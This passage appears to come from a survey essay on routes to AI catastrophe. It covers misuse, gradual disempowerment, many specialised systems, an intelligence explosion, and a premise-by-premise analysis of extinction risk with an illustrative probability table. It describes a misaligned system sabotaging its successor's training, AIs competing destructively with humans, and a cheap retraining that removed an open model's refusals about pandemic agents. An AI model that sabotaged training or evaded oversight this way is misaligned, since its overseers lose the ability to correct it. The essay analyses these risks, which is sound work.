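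Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts this safeguard will last. Understanding biology well enough to cure diseases also means understanding how to cause them, and armies and open-source developers will set different limits. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful about pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that making each company's AI obedient won't remove the danger, and may bring it closer by making AI easier to sell. Byrnes replies that alignment is the right goal if a single AI comes to dominate the world. Nielsen answers that alignment is still only one part of safety, and the part companies already have commercial reasons to pay for.

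Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will adapt, as they have to most inventions. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and defenders will have AI too. He replies that defence can be much harder than attack. Anyone can start a fire for free, but the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. The example counts slightly against him, since Americans live with fire well enough. His argument depends on whether there is a recipe for something far worse than fire. He describes a long exchange with someone he greatly respects who thinks this extremely unlikely, in which neither could prove the other wrong.

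This route doesn't require the machine to have human motives or conscious experience, because a person supplies the wish to kill. The machine also doesn't need to process information as people do. Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists, however it arose, so self-improvement isn't necessary either. The route may not even require superintelligence, since Grace mentions the possibility that minds only mildly more intelligent than ours could come up with highly destructive ideas.

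### Gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control of its future without anyone dying, and people might even prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to get it back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a catastrophe might happen without an explosion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. A government facing a rail strike has to negotiate because the trains have stopped. If AI runs the trains, rail workers have much less to bargain with. Chan and colleagues add that automating the main functions of a state could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

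This scenario doesn't require an AI system to want control or to improve itself. Voters and managers could sensibly take each step because the AI was cheaper or made fewer mistakes. A slow pace wouldn't necessarily help, since no single step would seem like the right time to object.

The hard part is showing that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may still be able to take them back. Nielsen doubts that switching systems off would be easy, and compares them to Facebook and X, which would be hard to shut down, even if they were bad for society, because so many powerful interests depend on them. This dependence is a good reason to expect resistance, but societies have removed powerful interests before.

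### Many specialised systems

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence has to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or training another service. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could do, but none would need long-term goals of its own. Services that develop other services could keep improving the collection. This would be recursive self-improvement without any program rewriting itself, and the improvement wouldn't have to be explosive.

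Drexler offered this partly as a safer prospect, and it weakens the argument about a paperclip maker with one fixed goal. But it doesn't stop people from misusing the services, and separate systems can do damage together that none of them would do alone. In 2010, trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash, in which American stock markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Prices soon recovered. A catastrophe would need a similar failure among systems that people can't easily restart, such as armed drones that respond to each other's movements.

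The systems might also be agents with goals, but no smarter than people. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne call this "supernumerosity" in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine millions of human-level AIs that control much of the economy and many weapons, and whose competition with humans ends in destruction. These AIs would need aims that conflicted with ours, but the aims wouldn't have to be human, and the AIs wouldn't have to improve themselves.

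### What an explosion would add

An explosion could make all these routes more dangerous by leaving less time to deal with them. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent recent statement of this concern. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

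They illustrate the possible speed with estimates of r from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, the efficiency of its software would take 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first nine doublings would then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

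Chan and colleagues expect such speed to do the most harm where defence depends on physical work. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might both speed up. Ord notes that AI's abilities could also advance faster than safety research and faster than a company can decide what to do next.

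Gaps between rivals would widen too. If progress became ten times as fast, a country six months behind another would be behind by five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and that a rival who saw such a lead coming might attack before it arrived. They add that the technology might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and that better defences could make conflict less likely.

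They also worry that people would lose oversight of AI research. Researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them, and a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successor. This danger comes from automation more than from speed. A company that let AI do all its research would lose oversight in the same way even if progress continued at today's pace, though it would have more time to discover problems.

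An explosion would also bring benefits sooner. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing, which might arrive years or decades earlier. Someone with a disease that AI could cure has a strong reason to want faster progress, and Chan and colleagues accept that governments should weigh the harm of delay.

Chan and colleagues say they are uncertain about much of this. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it did so generally, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI might also speed up safety research. They still want governments to start monitoring the automation of AI research now, because preparations could take longer than the explosion.

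### Which denials block the case for extinction?

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for human extinction to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either of two premises is false. The first is that AI will become powerful enough to destroy humanity, where "destroy" includes causing a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This premise is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful, or if humanity bans the research. The second is that such powerful systems will destroy humanity. It is false if the systems' goals keep them from doing so, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

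Someone can deny that there will be an explosion and still accept the first premise, that AI systems will become extremely powerful. Ordinary research could produce such systems more slowly, and millions of human-level AIs might be powerful enough. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so technical barriers would have to hold for that long. Thorstad's doubts about sustained, accelerating growth don't show that the barriers would last.

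Slower progress would still help. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban is most likely after an accident that AI has clearly caused, but an explosion might leave no time to impose one between the first such accident and a catastrophe. Slower progress would also give people longer to improve oversight, though oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. Even a constant 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

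Arguing that AI won't hate us is not enough to block the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we could survive without AI loving us, as long as powerful systems were interested only in mathematics, for example, or flew off into space and left us alone. But instrumental convergence could bring an indifferent system into conflict with people. And if the first superintelligences flew away, AI companies would go back to building ones that stayed and did useful things.

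Anyone defending the second premise also has to explain why nobody would survive or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and very different conditions, so a disaster that destroyed most governments might still leave survivors who could adapt. This objection is stronger against claims of literal extinction than against claims of the broader kinds of destruction that Cappelen and colleagues include.

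They estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the percentage chance that each protection works in four of their illustrations.

| View | Technical barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
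| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimates of how likely extinction is. The result depends partly on how many protections someone lists. For example, eight, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, would cut the moderate optimist's risk to 0.4 per cent.

Suppose the alignment fan becomes certain that there will be no explosion. With more time available, she might raise the chance of a ban from 20 to 40 per cent and the chance of successful oversight from 40 to 60 per cent. Her estimate of the risk would halve to 10.8 per cent. If she instead became certain that no AI system would ever have a goal that threatened humanity, this estimate would fall to zero, but she would still have to worry about the cultist who asks an obedient system for a virus.
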